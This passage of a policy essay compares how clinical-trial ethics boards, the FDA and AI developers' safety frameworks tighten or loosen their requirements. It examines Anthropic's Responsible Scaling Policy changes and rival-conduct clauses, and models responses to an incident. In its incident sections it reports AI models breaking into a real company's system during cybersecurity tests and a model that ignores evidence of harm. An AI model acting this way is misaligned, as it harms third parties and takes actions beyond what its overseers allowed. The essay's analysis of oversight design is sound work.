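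Duplicate review may also catch dangers that one board would miss. If ten boards each had an independent 20 per cent chance of spotting a danger, there would be an 89 per cent chance that at least one spotted it. Real boards are less independent, and a board that spots a danger protects only its own site unless it warns the others. A specialised central board might also do much better than 20 per cent. The designer can keep some of the benefit of many boards by letting every site send comments to the central board and requiring it to answer any that concern safety.

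### Operation TrialBlazer

Industry trials without federal funding fall outside the Common Rule, so each site's board may still review the same protocol. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan to win early drug trials back from countries such as China and Australia, would change this. It says that requirements including board approval and contract negotiation can delay the first patient's enrolment by up to 13 months.

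That figure is a maximum for several steps combined, and the plan doesn't estimate the boards' share. It lists budget and contract negotiations as key barriers, and notes that agreeing a budget alone can take several months. Saving 40 days by using a single board, as in the flu trial, would cut the 13 months by about a tenth. An earlier stage takes longer on average, with companies needing 380 days to get from requesting a first meeting with the FDA to submitting their application.

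Some of the remedies wouldn't remove any protection. Some boards wait for the FDA's 30-day review to end before they start their own, so reviewing at the same time could save up to a month. Companies also do work that nobody requires. Some submit more than six months of data on a drug's stability, although the FDA recommends only enough to cover the planned trial. HHS admits that the FDA has not communicated its requirements clearly, and the agency believes that asking only for what a first trial needs could save 6 to 12 months. Removing a rule saves little if applicants keep following it to be safe, and sponsors may hold back after changing a protocol even when they don't have to wait for an answer. The FDA therefore plans an online tracker to show when it has looked at a change and has no objection.

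The single-board requirement for industry is still only a proposal. The plan describes the FDA as "considering" it, and BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) pointed out in June that it needs formal rulemaking, which can take more than a year. On that timetable it would not bind any trial before mid-2027. The FDA's record suggests rulemaking could take longer. In September 2022 the agency proposed aligning its rules on research participants with the Common Rule, and it had not finalised them by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

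The plan promises to maintain "the highest ethical and safety standards" and asserts that duplicate reviews bring participants no corresponding benefit. It cites no data on injuries with or without duplicate reviews, and the National Institutes of Health intends to measure mainly how quickly trials start and whether they succeed. The claim about duplicate reviews may be right, since British committees reviewing the same study spent much of their time on points that most of the others never raised. But HHS would be loosening a safeguard on the basis of expert opinion, the same kind of evidence that supported adding it. HHS could first introduce the rule for a randomly chosen half of new trials, and compare injuries and participants' understanding as well as speed.

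### Five devices for revising a gate

A designer can decide in advance how requirements will change. Each method below counters one form of drift, and some worsen the other.

| Device | Drift it counters | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Accretion, because someone has to justify keeping the requirement | Officials renew everything in one batch, or a company lets a costly safeguard lapse |
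| Deadline with default approval | Accretion, especially of delay | Applicants swamp the reviewers, or reviewers call applications incomplete to restart the clock |
| Required reasons for a change | Mainly hollowing out, because a weaker rule leaves a record | The decider calls a substantive change a clarification |
| Independent sign-off on loosening | Hollowing out | The decider picks a friendly signatory or describes the change as neutral |
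| Trigger that can tighten or loosen | Both | Whoever does the counting stops looking, so the count falls |

Expiry dates should have different defaults for ethics boards and AI release decisions. An ethics board's consent requirement should end on its expiry date unless someone produces evidence for it, but when an AI developer's finding that a model is safe expires, the stricter safeguards should apply. The Common Rule requires regulators to re-examine its definition of identifiable data and samples every four years, partly because new technology can reveal whose they are. This is weaker than an expiry date because the old definition stays in force if regulators miss the deadline.

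The history of US drug law shows the risk of default approval. In 1937 a toxic antibiotic syrup killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress gave the FDA the power to review new drugs for safety. If the FDA did not respond within 60 days, a drug was approved automatically. When thalidomide's American distributor applied in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. This let her get around the deadline and spared thousands of children from harm. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and ended automatic approval.

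The FDA still uses a form of default approval at an earlier stage of drug review. An application to begin testing a drug on people takes effect 30 days after the agency receives it, unless the agency objects. The difference makes sense because a first trial exposes a few dozen people under observation, while an approved drug can reach millions. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could use default approval for a small internal experiment that it can stop, but it would be reckless to use it for releasing a model that others can download and keep.

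Triggers for revising a requirement often only tighten it. US nuclear regulators require radiation exposure to be "as low as reasonably achievable", and Roots of Progress argues that any invention that makes nuclear power cheaper therefore gives them room to demand more protection. The rule sets no level at which exposure is low enough. Other countries and the US Navy have adopted the same principle, and some apply it more moderately, so the wording alone doesn't determine how strict regulators are. An error budget specifies when to loosen requirements as well as when to tighten them, but it suits only harms frequent enough to count.

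### How AI frameworks change their own rules

Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, with reasons for most of them, which makes some loosening easy to examine. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit. It disclosed the lapse and doubled the limit to six months in the next version of the policy, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests. The reason is sensible, but a two-week grace period would have covered a three-day delay. Models can improve a great deal in the extra three months at the pace METR now measures.

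The log gives the least detail about the biggest change, version 3.0, which withdrew the promise to pause. The entry describes the update as a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to an explanation elsewhere. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for several minor versions but not for this one. A line-by-line comparison of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, so a table of each promise removed, weakened or added would be more useful.

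Independent sign-off is weak too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and they also decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for a release to go ahead. The board must approve the changes but only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can veto the choice of reviewers for a Risk Report, but not changes to the rules the report must follow. Revisions since February have both strengthened and weakened oversight. Version 3.2 gave the Trust its power over reviewers, while version 3.4 reduced the guaranteed readership of unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

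Frameworks also contain clauses that change a developer's obligations according to what its rivals do.

| Framework | Rivals' conduct | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | A rival is about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection | May lower its safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements |
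| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No rival will soon have a highly capable model | Must delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Every rival with such a model can show that the risk is contained | Must match their protection, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

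The first two clauses let a careless rival lower the standard. OpenAI limits this effect by promising to announce any adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, although that requires little if the rival has almost none. Under the clauses in version 3.4, good conduct by rivals can instead raise Anthropic's obligations. The last of these clauses is the most practical, because Anthropic can copy a published safeguard without knowing how far ahead anyone is.

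The board and the Trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, so this way of loosening the requirements does need independent approval. Anthropic can avoid needing that approval by concluding that the overall risk is low, so outside reviewers should examine that conclusion most closely.

Meeting a safety threshold can have little effect. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, "based on what we expect from future models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says the model has probably not met it. Both statements can be true, because the threshold covers expected progress as well as current models. But the policy guarantees an outside review only when a heavily redacted Risk Report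 covers a model that has met the threshold. The policy's two strongest clauses about rivals also seem unlikely to apply, because Amodei puts US competitors within a few months of Anthropic and nobody has strong evidence that they have all contained the risk. A designer could avoid this gap by making the announcement trigger a consequence, such as an outside review within 30 days.

Anthropic handles the removal of safety goals more openly. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of each goal the company has finished or substantially changed. In October the company retired its goal of finding more ways round its filters than paid outside testers do. It had compared an automated system with the results of bounty programmes run between April and September, and judged that it had met the goal early. Readers can compare that claim with the original promise.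 They would also need to know whether the system keeps its advantage as models and attackers improve, so a company that retires such a goal should schedule a repeat of the test.

### Choosing a response to an incident

Suppose a developer runs 500 batches of cybersecurity tests a year. In one of them, someone leaves an internet connection open, and a model breaks into a real company's system. The developer estimates that without any change this would happen four times a year, at an average cost of $500,000 per incident. It could do nothing, add an automatic check that the connection is closed, or have a committee approve every batch. The figures are invented.

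| Response | Cost per year | Share of break-ins prevented | Harm averted per year | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $0 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Automatic check | $100,000 | 80% | $1.6 million | $1.5 million |
| Committee approval | $1.75 million | 50% | $1 million | −$750,000 |

The committee prevents fewer break-ins because it reads the test plan, where the connection is listed as closed. With the automatic check already in place, only 0.8 break-ins a year remain, and adding the committee would stop half of them. The committee would then be worth its cost only if the average break-in did more than about $4.4 million of damage. That much damage is plausible for a model that can spread through thousands of systems, so the developer might require committee approval for its most capable models and use only the automatic check for the rest.

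A targeted fix works only if the developer has found the cause. Anthropic did not conclude until September that a faulty set-up was only part of the reason for its break-ins, and closing a connection does not correct a model that ignores evidence of harm. The developer should therefore re-examine its diagnosis after a few months, and may also need to change how it trains the model.

Sometimes the rules should stay unchanged after someone is harmed. If a trial enrols 600 volunteers and serious harm affects one in 600, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one serious injury even when everyone follows sound rules. The board should find out how the injury happened, but a single case gives it little reason to change the rules for every other study. An AI developer that expected no break-ins can't use this argument, because even one break-in shows that its estimate was wrong.

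In the first days after an incident, nobody knows the cause, and a broad stop can be the safest choice. Anthropic's halt to its cybersecurity tests in July and OpenAI's training delay in September were both stops of this kind. If the developer sets up a committee then, it should also set an end date, perhaps six months away. The committee would continue only if it had caught dangers that the automatic check missed. Its members could request trivial changes just to look useful, so the developer should include a few deliberately faulty test plans among those it submits and see whether the members notice the faults.
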